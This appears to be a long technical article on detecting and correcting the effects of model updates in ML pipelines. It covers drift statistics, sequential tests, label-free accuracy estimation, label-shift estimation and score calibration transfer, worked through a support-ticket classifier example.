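The share of outputs in a valid format is the easiest property to check. The check should cover the exact values that downstream rules expect, including capitalization. Field frequencies (how often each field appears and how often it takes each value) can reveal a change that leaves every output valid. For example, if a model fills in a customer's account number in 90% of cases before an update and 70% after it, a downstream component that needs the number will find it missing more often. For agents, the order of tool calls is also worth recording. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*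 (2025) lists it, along with format and reasoning style, among the things that model updates change.

The length of a model's output often changes when the model stops following an instruction or adds unrequested text. A length monitor would have detected GPT-4's suddenly short replies to the prime-number questions in 2023 without access to the correct answers.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Suppose refusals rise from 0.5% to 1% of 10,000 requests a day. The two-proportion test gives a z of 4.1, but the stability index is only 0.0035 because the bin is small. A rare but important outcome therefore needs its own alarm. An update can also make the refusal count wrong. If the monitor searches for "I can't help with that" and the new version phrases its refusals differently, the measured rate falls even though the true rate may have risen.

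These properties can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. Bajaj cites a study of agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. But outputs with the usual format, length and field frequencies can still be wrong.

### How well the statistics detect shifts

*Failing Loudly* was an influential early comparison of these methods. Rabanser and colleagues trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and altered the test images in many ways, for instance by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. They then measured how often each method detected the change at a 5% significance level:

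| What the method compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores (KS test on each class) | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's decisions (chi-squared test on counts) | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels (KS test on each pixel) | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images, with a classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The scores gave better results than the decisions at every sample size, which is another reason to store the scores. With 10,000 images, the score method detected every large shift but only 54% of small ones.

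Some of the shifts it detected were harmless. When the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on another, the shift was obvious but the classifier worked as well as before. They suggest labelling the examples that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on those. This took far fewer labels than a full test.

In these experiments the classifier stayed fixed, so any change in the scores came from changes in the images. After an update, the same test also detects score changes caused by the new model.

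*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested how often monitors raise false alarms. Each daily batch of census records, with 14 features, came from the same distribution as the reference data, so every alarm was false. With an alarm level of 0.2, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 12 days at 150, and on 1.6 days at 200 (averages of five runs). The cause is sampling error. With ten bins and n records, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 9/n for each feature, which is 0.18 at 50 records and 0.045 at 200. The problem disappears at 10,000 tickets a day, but it could return if the company monitored a small category of tickets separately.

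Singh's results for the other monitors are harder to rely on. The paper concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but its detailed tables give the same number with and without the correction.

Other monitors track a model's errors, so they need labels. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compares ten of them on 16 datasets. It counts the first alarm within a set period after a change as a true detection, later alarms in that period as repeated alarms, and all others as false alarms. No monitor was best on every measure. ADWIN, which compares recent errors with earlier ones over a window of varying length, detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but took longer to detect changes. Gradual changes were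 generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

Iovine and colleagues also found that a monitor's reliability depends on the model it monitors. On one dataset, DDM went about 238,000 examples between false alarms with a simple probabilistic classifier, but only about 1,400 with a decision tree. These were different kinds of model, so an ordinary update may have a much smaller effect. Still, an operator who replaces a model can't assume that its monitor will keep the same false-alarm rate.

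The monitor's baseline can also become outdated. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes controls for AI agents, warns that comparing a new model with the old model's baseline can cause false alarms or a false sense of coverage. When an agent's model changes, its controls would suspend the agent until a validation run has produced a new baseline. If an operator replaces the baseline without that validation, the monitor will treat any fault in the new version as normal.

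### Repeated checks and detection delay

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 18 false alarms a year, and *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes getting at least one as almost certain. Monitoring many features produces even more. Shankar and Parameswaran describe teams that compute a KS statistic for each of thousands of features and get so many alarms that they struggle to tell which matter.

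A sequential test lets the company check after every ticket and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One version works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Suppose the usual flagged share is 18% and the company wants to detect a rise to 26%. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.26/0.18 (about 1.44) after each flagged ticket and by 0.74/0.82 (about 0.90) after each unflagged one.

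If the share is still 18%, the expected multiplier is 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the share has risen to 26%, the stake reaches 20 after about 150 tickets, or roughly 20 minutes of traffic. The 1 in 20 limit assumes that tickets are independent and that the normal share is constant. If Mondays always bring more urgent tickets, the test will raise alarms on Mondays even when the model is working normally.

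The time between a change and the alarm is the detection delay. In this test it depends on when the change happens, because the stake shrinks while the share remains at 18%. After one normal day, the stake is typically so small that the test would need about 9,300 more tickets to detect the rise. For an announced update, the company can avoid this extra delay by starting the test when the new version goes live.

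For unannounced updates, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test is more practical. It adds up the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long period without change does not delay detection. The drawback is that it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator has to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses such a test to detect whether and when a model's probabilities stop matching the outcomes.

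Oda compared repeated and sequential testing in a small study. In borderline cases, repeated testing gave a firm diagnosis in 63% of runs, but these were split almost evenly between two possible causes. The sequential test mostly deferred judgment. Oda puts its extra delay at 20%, but in another comparison in the same paper, the sequential test took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to detect clear changes.

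In the same study, when the labels arrived 1,000 examples late, Oda's monitor took 1,000 examples longer to detect a change in the relation between inputs and classes. A monitor that used only the inputs needed no labels, but it missed every change of this kind.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because a change in outputs does not show how accuracy has changed, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. The simplest method reuses accuracies measured earlier. In an example from Shankar and Parameswaran, a model that predicts taxi tips was right for 80% of rides in one neighbourhood and 50% in another. If the latest data contain 100 rides from the first and 500 from the second, the estimate is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500)/600 = 55%. This assumes that accuracy within each neighbourhood has stayed the same, but an update to the model can change it.

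Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) treats the model's scores as probabilities, so they must be calibrated. Suppose the old classifier's threshold is 0.2, and its scores average 0.5 on the 1,800 tickets it flags and 0.0122 on the 8,200 it doesn't. Without new labels, CBPE estimates 1,800 × 0.5 = 900 urgent tickets among those flagged and 8,200 × 0.0122 ≈ 100 among the rest, which matches the true counts.

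Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the method's accuracy estimate is unbiased when the scores are calibrated, and show how to calculate a confidence interval for it. In their experiments on synthetic data, the method often beat more complex ones, but the best method depended heavily on the case. The method's errors often grew in proportion to the calibration error. Two of the four authors work at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software.

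An update that changes calibration can therefore make the estimate wrong. Suppose the new classifier flags 2,600 tickets, again with an average score of 0.5, and the other 7,400 have an average score of 0.01. The method estimates 1,300 urgent tickets among those flagged and 74 among the rest. In the paired run, the new version flagged only 950 urgent tickets and missed 50. The estimated urgent share of flagged tickets is 50%, but the true share is 37%. The estimated total is 1,374 urgent tickets instead of 1,000, so the model's overconfidence looks like a rise in the number of urgent tickets customers sent.

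Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, does not take the scores at face value. It has two steps:

1. On labelled data, find the confidence level c for which the share of examples above c equals the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90%, c is the level that 90% of the examples exceed.
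2. On new, unlabelled data, use the share of examples above c as the estimate of accuracy. If 84% exceed it, the estimate is 84%.

Across a range of image and text datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But c is specific to one version of the model. If an update pushes every score closer to 0 or 1 without changing any decision, accuracy stays at 90% while perhaps 96% of examples exceed the old c, so the operator would see a false improvement.

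The remedy is to run labelled reference examples through the new version and find c again. This needs no new labels if the old examples still resemble current traffic. The labelled examples can also show whether CBPE's scores are still calibrated.

No method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs is not enough to determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. Further assumptions must determine how the new inputs relate to their classes. In their example, the same unlabelled data imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift.

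Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested several of these methods on chest X-rays. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points for images from the same source as the training data and about 5 points for images from other hospitals' datasets. Confidence-based estimation gave very poor estimates of the share of positive diagnoses that were correct, which the researchers attribute to poor calibration. A version of ATC with separate confidence levels for positive and negative predictions did best on average. All the methods performed poorly when the share of patients with the disease changed.

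Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, adjust the calibration to the new mix of inputs before estimating accuracy. Kivimäki (2025) reports in *Confidence-based monitoring* that their method gave the best estimates in tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models. The method has no guarantee when the relation between inputs and classes changes, which an upstream update can cause for a downstream model. For example, if the update halves the urgency scores of tickets, the downstream model should now treat a score of 0.4 as it used to treat 0.8. Until someone retrains it, the model may be confidently wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this as a blind spot of confidence-based monitoring.

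Sandoval and Topcu train small models, called probes, to estimate the probability that a safety classifier's verdict is wrong, using the classifier's internal state rather than its stated confidence. They then monitor those estimates with a CUSUM test, which needs no labels. With the classifier Llama-Guard-3, the monitor detected all ten kinds of harmful content that the researchers had left out of the probes' training. The new content typically made up 11.5% of the traffic by the first alarm. The classifier's weights stayed fixed throughout. When operators fine-tune the classifier, they have to refit the probes because its internal state has changed.

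## Label-shift estimation and what an update does to it

A rise in the flagged share of tickets from 18% to 26% doesn't directly show whether customers are sending more urgent tickets, because half of the tickets that the old classifier flagged were routine. Quantification methods estimate the true class mix from a classifier's outputs without new labels. They assume that the classifier stays the same while the class mix changes. An update changes the classifier, so their estimates can show a surge of urgent tickets that never happened.

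### From outputs back to classes

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a model to detect pneumonia from X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The paper's method, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), estimates the actual January rate using only labelled examples from August and the model's outputs in January.

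Let q(y) be the current share of cases in true class y, and q(ŷ) the current share of cases that get output ŷ. Each class contributes to an output according to how common the class is and how often its members get that output:

q(ŷ) = Σ_y q(ŷ|y) × q(y)

Under label shift, the examples within each class look the same as before. The same classifier therefore gives them the same mix of outputs, so q(ŷ|y) equals the old p(ŷ|y), which the operator can measure on labelled examples. In matrix form:

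output shares = C × class shares, so class shares = C⁻¹ × output shares

Here C is the confusion matrix, with one column for each true class showing what share of that class gets each output. In the ticket example, the old classifier flags 90% of urgent tickets and 10% of routine ones. If u is the urgent share:

0.26 = 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u), so u = (0.26 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20

The old confusion matrix therefore implies that the share of urgent tickets has risen from 10% to 20%. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this calculation in 1966.

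BBSE has three stated conditions:

- The change is a label shift.
- Every class that occurs now also occurs in the labelled data.
- The matrix C is invertible. With two classes, this means only that the classifier flags urgent and routine tickets at different rates.

The proof also assumes that the classifier is fixed. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise. The calculation above divides by 0.8, the gap between the two flagging rates. If the classifier flagged 55% of urgent tickets and 45% of routine ones, the divisor would be 0.1, and any sampling error in the flagged share would become ten times as large in the estimate.

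The same reasoning gives a test for label shift. When the conditions hold, the class mix has changed if and only if the output mix has changed, so an operator can apply an ordinary two-sample test to the outputs. Lipton and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, testing the classifier's outputs detected a change more often than testing the images, and Rabanser and colleagues later found the same. Training the classifier further made the test more sensitive.

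### Using the scores

BBSE, in its basic form, treats a ticket that barely reaches the threshold like one that scores 0.99. An older method uses the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating unknown quantities by repeated guessing and correction:

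1. Start with the old class shares, p(y), as the estimate of the new ones, q(y).
2. Multiply each ticket's score for each class by q(y)/p(y), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average the adjusted scores over all tickets to get a new estimate of q(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the old classifier gives every flagged ticket a score of 0.5 and every other ticket 0.0122, which are the true frequencies of urgent tickets in the two groups. If it now flags 26% of tickets, EM's estimate of the urgent share rises from 10% to 13.9%, 16.7% and 18.3% over three iterations, and eventually settles at 20%. A flagged ticket's adjusted score is then 0.69 instead of 0.5, because urgent tickets have become more common. EM's estimate matches BBSE's here because there are only two different scores. More varied scores would give EM more information.

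In a test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers from two classes and then changed the mix. When one class made up 10% of the new data, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. Adjusting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true class shares.

Like confidence-based performance estimation, EM needs calibrated scores. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and scores flagged tickets at 0.7 when only half of them are urgent. EM then starts from the true share of 10% and settles at about 16%, even if neither the tickets nor the classifier has changed.

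Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) partly fix this in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* by replacing the true old shares with the classifier's average scores on held-out data from the old period. In this example, the baseline would be 13.6%, and EM would return the same figure if nothing had changed. They also found that a common calibration method, which rescales all scores by a single number, often leaves some classes' scores too high on average. With an extra correction for each class, EM outperformed BBSE and a refined version of it across several image datasets.

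*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu et al., 2020) proves that EM's estimate converges to the true class mix as data accumulate if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. The scores must be calibrated jointly across all classes, because calibrating each class separately is not enough. In an example the paper works out exactly, EM's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so EM is least reliable when the class mix has changed most.

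### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods improve on both BBSE and EM when label shift holds. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose LEIP, which first counts the classifier's most confident predictions, then goes through the rest from most to least confident, adjusting each to the class mix counted so far. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, in the ratios of new to old class shares. The results are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under a severe shift and with 2,500 labelled examples.

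| Method | Uncalibrated scores | Calibrated with a correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 50.1 | – |
| RLLS, a refined version of BBSE | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 2.1 |

The confusion-matrix method is clearly better with uncalibrated scores and worse with well-calibrated ones, so an operator who doesn't know whether a classifier is calibrated has good reason to prefer this method. Zhang and colleagues also warn against automatically adjusting predictions to the estimated class mix. Under severe shift, this adjustment slightly raised accuracy but markedly lowered average recall across classes, because the classifier missed more cases from the rare classes.

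In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) estimate the full distribution of scores within each class and find the class mix that best explains the new scores. When they ranked six methods by error on 42 datasets, theirs had an average rank of 1.9, compared with 2.5 for EM, 4.1 for BBSE and 4.6 for counting predictions. They acknowledge that their method relies strongly on label shift.

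Operators also need to know how precise an estimate is. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) starts with a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each output share, then finds every class mix consistent with all of them. Suppose the company knows that its old classifier flags 87–93% of urgent tickets and 8–12% of routine ones, and that the current flagged share is 25–27%. The urgent share is lowest when both flagging rates are at their maximum and the flagged share is at its minimum, which gives (0.25 − 0.12)/(0.93 − 0.12) = 16%. It is highest at the opposite extremes, which give (0.27 − 0.08)/(0.87 − 0.08) = 24%.

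This interval accounts for sampling error but not for a failure of the label-shift assumption. Li and colleagues tested their method on street scenes from Singapore and Boston, where the assumption probably fails. They used class ratios to build sets of possible labels that were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. Even sets built from the true class ratios contained it less often than that. Sets built from their intervals contained it more than 90% of the time, but only because the intervals were wide enough to make up for some of the violation. The intervals narrow as the samples grow, so larger samples give less of this protection.

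*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) addresses data that arrive in a continuous stream. An estimator that adjusts after every ticket could be risky in a pipeline with unannounced model updates, because it would gradually treat the effect of a new model as a change in the tickets.

### Two explanations for the same flagged share

The estimate of 20% urgent tickets assumes that the old flagging rates still apply. But the same 26% could come from the same tickets as before and a new version that flags 18.9% of routine tickets, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.189 = 0.26. The paired run in the previous section found something close to this:

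| Explanation | Urgent share | Urgent tickets flagged | Routine tickets flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More urgent tickets, old flagging rates | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| Same tickets, more false alarms | 10% | 90% | 18.9% | 26% |
| Result of the paired run | 10% | 95% | 18.3% | 26% |

If urgent tickets had doubled, 1,800 of the 2,600 flagged tickets would be urgent, and the company might need more staff. If the new version is instead producing more false alarms, the company might need a higher threshold.

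The flagged share can't separate the explanations because it provides one equation with three unknowns: the urgent share and the two flagging rates. Label-shift methods solve the equation by keeping both rates at their old values, but an upstream update can change those rates. More tickets would measure the 26% more precisely but would not add a second equation. The interval of 16% to 24% calculated above doesn't include the true share of 10%.

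The test for label shift has the same problem. It would raise an alarm here even though the class mix hasn't changed, and it could also miss a real shift. If urgent tickets rose to 15% of the total while an update cut the flagging rate for routine tickets to 5.3%, the flagged share would stay at 18%.

In the previous section, the new version's scores averaged 0.5 on the tickets it flagged and 0.01 on the rest. If every ticket in each group has the average score, EM estimates an urgent share of 19%, close to BBSE's 20%. This doesn't independently confirm BBSE's estimate, because the two methods agree only as a result of each relying on something the update changed. BBSE uses the old flagging rates, which no longer hold, and EM uses scores that are now too high for flagged tickets.

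The outputs can sometimes rule out label shift. If the flagged share fell to 8%, BBSE would give an impossible urgent share of −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative results to zero because sampling error can produce them for rare classes. An operator with thousands of tickets should examine a negative value before setting it to zero, since it may mean that the matrix is out of date.

Dividing the scores into more bands gives a stronger check. Suppose the old version gave low, middle and high scores to 80%, 10% and 10% of routine tickets, and to 5%, 5% and 90% of urgent ones. If 20% of tickets are urgent, the overall shares should be 65%, 9% and 26%. If the company sees 55%, 19% and 26%, no mix of routine and urgent tickets would produce those shares under the old version's score patterns. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which weights the old labelled examples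 to match the estimated class mix and compares them with the new data. But an updated version could happen to produce 65%, 9% and 26% too, so passing the check doesn't prove that the classifier behaves as before.

An experiment in biology shows how badly these estimates can do when the measurement process changes. Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, copied cell-type labels from one dataset to another by matching similar cells. The datasets came from the same tissue, but laboratories had measured gene activity in separated cells for one and in intact tissue for the other. The copying method works better if it knows how common each cell type is in the new data:

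| Class mix supplied to the method | Cells labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Old mix | 39.3% |
| EM estimate | 40.9% |
| BBSE estimate | 45.1% |
| Estimate from the most similar labelled cells | 61.6% |
| True mix | 71.8% |

EM closed 5% of the gap between the old and true mixes, BBSE closed 18%, and a simple vote among the most similar labelled cells closed 69%. An upstream update also changes how a downstream component's inputs are measured, though usually less than switching laboratory techniques does.

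### Measuring the confusion matrix again

The missing information is how often the new version flags tickets of each class. The company can measure this by running the new version on a labelled reference set. Suppose it has 500 urgent and 500 routine tickets, and the new version flags 475 and 92 of them. The flagging rates are then 95% and 18.4%, and:

u = (0.26 − 0.184)/(0.95 − 0.184) = 9.9%

The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 14%, which rules out a doubling to 20%. The company needed no new labels. The reference set doesn't need the same class mix as current traffic, because each flagging rate is measured within one class. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers from every class if the operator can choose. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the routine tickets, so adding more of those would narrow the interval most.

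Each test of a hosted model also requires an API call. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial speech, sentiment and facial-expression services on the same labelled data in 2020 and 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 service-dataset combinations. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it transcribed "four" as "five" more often. Tests for input drift could not have detected this change because the inputs were identical.

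The MASA algorithm measured the new confusion matrix with up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling needed for the same precision. It groups the labelled examples by true class and difficulty, and sends more queries from groups where the service's answers vary. If the service always recognises the digit "one" correctly, a few queries are enough for that digit. MASA still needs a large labelled set to choose from.

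The remedy also fails if the reference set no longer resembles current traffic. Suppose the company has since launched a product that generates many routine questions with alarming wording. The new version flags 18.4% of the routine tickets in the reference set but 22% of those arriving now. If 10% of current tickets were urgent, it would flag 29.3% of all tickets, and the calculation would put the urgent share at 14%. A similar error occurs if the developers trained the new version on the reference tickets, since it would probably make fewer mistakes on them than on new ones.

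*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method for changes like the product launch. The method divides each class into unknown subclasses and assumes that only their shares change. Routine questions about the new product could be one subclass, but the method helps only if the old data contain some examples of it.

While the old version still runs, the company can check the reference set by estimating the urgent share twice from the same live tickets, using each version's outputs with its own matrix. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one matrix is wrong for current traffic. Agreement is weaker evidence that both matrices are right, because new kinds of tickets could bias both estimates in the same way.

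A small number of fresh labels avoids these assumptions. If staff label 400 randomly chosen current tickets and find 40 urgent, the estimate is 10% with a standard error of 1.5 points. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a standard way to combine such labels with a model's predictions, which adds the average error on the labelled cases to the average prediction on the rest. If the new version flagged 104 of the 400 tickets, the average error is (40 − 104)/400, or −16 points, and the combined estimate is 26% − 16% = 10%. Its standard error would be about 2 points, so counting the labels alone is more precise with a classifier this prone to false alarms.

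### Updates to an upstream filter

The confusion matrix can become outdated even if nobody changes the classifier. Suppose another model answers easy tickets automatically and passes the rest to the classifier. The classifier receives its usual 10,000 tickets a day and flags 1,800 of them, of which 900 are urgent and 900 are routine. An update to the first model then removes another 4,000 easy tickets a day, all of them routine tickets that the classifier would not have flagged.

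The classifier now receives 6,000 tickets and still flags 1,800, so the flagged share rises to 30%. The old matrix gives an urgent share of (0.30 − 0.1)/0.8 = 25%, but the true share is 1,000/6,000, or 17%. The remaining routine tickets are harder, so the classifier now flags 18% of those it receives instead of 10%.

If the filter had removed 4,000 routine tickets at random, the classifier would have flagged 900 urgent and 500 routine tickets. The flagged share would be 23.3%, and the old matrix would correctly give an urgent share of 17%. Saerens and colleagues state the underlying condition that the selection of cases must depend only on their class. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) likewise distinguishes selection by outcome, which produces label shift, from selection by the inputs, which produces covariate shift.

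A filter that reads the ticket's text selects by the inputs, so it causes covariate shift, in which a given text is as likely to be urgent as before. The average of the classifier's scores would still give the right urgent share if each score were correct for its particular text. Scores that are correct only on average can become wrong when the mix of tickets changes. Among the tickets that the classifier doesn't flag, the urgent share has risen from 100 in 8,200 (0.0122) to 100 in 4,200 (0.0238), so a score of 0.0122 for all of them would now be too low.

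The company therefore needs to know what changed before it chooses an estimator. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested these estimators under label shift and paid much less attention to other shifts, so published tests offer limited help with filters. After a filter update, the most direct remedy is to run the labelled reference tickets through the new filter and measure the classifier's flagging rates on those that pass.

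### Updates that change the list of classes

Label-shift methods estimate how common each class is within a fixed list, but an update can change the list. If a new version adds the category "fraud" to billing, technical and other, the old confusion matrix has no row for it. This mismatch is easy to notice unless a downstream rule converts every unknown label to "other".

A class can also disappear from the label set. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort breast tumours into six types and tested it on 987 patients whose records used a five-type standard (*Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*). The model assigned 75 patients to claudin-low, the type missing from the standard, and all 75 counted as errors. Removing claudin-low from the possible answers raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7% without any change to the model.

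They also ran EM without removing the type. It estimated that 7.5% of the patients had claudin-low tumours, when the correct figure under that standard was zero, so the estimate made an absent class look like a rare one. Two other procedures designed to detect a missing class from the unlabelled data were also unreliable. Liu and colleagues conclude that operators should take the list of classes from the documentation instead of inferring it from predictions.

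A change in what a category covers is hardest to see when its name stays the same. Suppose 40% of tickets are billing, 30% technical and 30% other, and the new version moves login problems, which are 10% of all tickets, from "other" to "technical". The technical share rises to 40%, and BBSE with the old matrix would show a surge in technical problems. Running the new version on the reference set would not correct this by itself, because the stored labels still place login problems under "other", so the new matrix would count the version's intended behaviour as errors. The estimate would then describe the old categories, which is useful for comparison with earlier months but not for staffing the teams that now receive the tickets. To estimate the new categories, the company has to relabel the login problems in the reference set.

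## Carrying score calibration from the old version to the new

Once the company has measured the new version's flagging rates, it knows that the model caused the rise to 2,600 flagged tickets a day. The simplest fix is to raise the threshold. That works if only one rule uses the score, but other teams may have their own thresholds, including teams that the classifier's owners don't know about. The company can instead leave every threshold alone and convert each new score to the old scale before any downstream system uses it. This conversion, called calibration transfer, gives the new version's scores the same meaning as the old version's.

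Customers of hosted classifiers face the same problem. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the toxicity measured for GPT-3 fell from 0.75 to 0.62 only because researchers used a later version of Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity.

The conversion should be strictly increasing, so that a ticket with a higher new score also gets a higher converted score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a study of threat scores in cybersecurity, proves that such a conversion leaves the AUC unchanged. It therefore can't change how well the new version ranks tickets.

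Another approach is to stop storing thresholds as fixed numbers. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* concerns ORES, a service that predicts whether a wiki edit is damaging. Some tools query the service for the threshold that meets a given target, such as 90% recall (the true-positive rate), and can repeat the query after an update.

### A term from spectroscopy

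A spectrometer records how a sample interacts with light at many wavelengths, and a calibration model turns that record into a measurement, such as the moisture content of corn. According to *Miniaturized NIR Spectroscopy in Food Analysis and Quality Control*, the model is generally valid only for the spectrometer that supplied its training data. Calibration transfer makes the model work on another spectrometer. *Calibration Transfer Based on Affine Invariance for NIR without Transfer Standards* also applies the term to a single instrument that has changed over time, which is closer to a model update.

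One common method resembles a paired run. Technicians measure a few samples, called transfer standards, on both instruments and calculate a correction from the differences, without needing to know the samples' true composition. Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky (2020), in *Graph-based calibration transfer*, tested a model for corn moisture whose typical error was 0.20 on its own instrument and 0.61 on a second one. With three glass standards, their method reduced the error on the second instrument to 0.21. An older method failed with the same standards because it introduced features of the glass into the corn measurements. A reference set that doesn't resemble current tickets creates a similar risk for a classifier.

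### Converting scores to probabilities

Before choosing a conversion, the company has to decide which meaning of the old scores the rest of the pipeline depended on. A score of 0.6 might have meant that 60% of tickets with that score were urgent, that 18% of all tickets scored higher, or that 10% of routine tickets scored higher. If the update changed only the scale, one conversion preserves all three meanings. Otherwise, the company has to choose which one to preserve.

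Platt scaling preserves the first meaning. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, introduced it for a type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. It fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

P(urgent) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

Here s is the score, and the operator chooses the a and b that best fit the labels. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng) gives an improved algorithm for finding them. If a is −4 and b is 6, a score of 0.6 becomes a probability of 40%. The tickets stay in the same order as long as b is positive. The method needs few labels because it estimates only two numbers, but it fails if the true relation between score and probability has a different shape from this formula's curve.

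Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape except that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled examples. Suppose the company has labelled five tickets:

| New score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Routine | Urgent | Routine | Urgent | Urgent |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

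The tickets at 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the method gives both of them their average. It interpolates for scores between two examples, so 0.3 becomes 0.25, and it changes any score above 0.8 to 1. The method fails here by treating every ticket above 0.6 as certainly urgent based on two labels. It also gives tickets at 0.6 and 0.9 the same new score, so a downstream rule can't set a threshold between them.

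More labels reduce both problems. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) recalibrated Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability for each option in a list, such as ticket categories. They grouped the questions by type and number of options. Platt scaling needed about 20 labelled examples per group to approach its best results, and isotonic regression needed about 80. The examples and labels were synthetic, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

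Their results also show that using one conversion for everything can make calibration worse. On questions with twelve options, Laya's average confidence was 95% but its accuracy was 72%. On questions with three to five options, it was slightly underconfident. A single correction for all questions raised the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.073 to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Correcting each group separately reduced the average error across groups from 0.143 to 0.073. A ticket classifier that becomes overconfident about billing and underconfident about technical faults would also need separate conversions.

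Both methods also depend on how common each class is. The reference set from the previous section has 500 urgent and 500 routine tickets, but only 10% of live tickets are urgent. A ticket that has a 50% chance of being urgent in the reference set has a 10% chance in live traffic, so the company would have to weight the routine examples nine times as heavily when fitting the curve. For the same reason, the conversion goes out of date if urgent tickets later become more common.

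Labels from the wrong kind of data can do more harm than a small sample. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested eleven ways of scoring whether a generated text is faithful to its source. For each of nine datasets, he fitted the conversion on the other eight. BARTScore ranked one set of summaries fairly well (AUC 0.735), but the threshold was in the wrong place, so only 22% of its decisions were correct. When the labels came from the same kind of text, isotonic regression was more accurate on average than Platt scaling (66.9% against 63.8%), but when they came from different kinds, it was less accurate (62.8% against 64.0%). Isotonic regression is more flexible, so it fits its examples more closely, which helps only if they resemble the data it is later used on.

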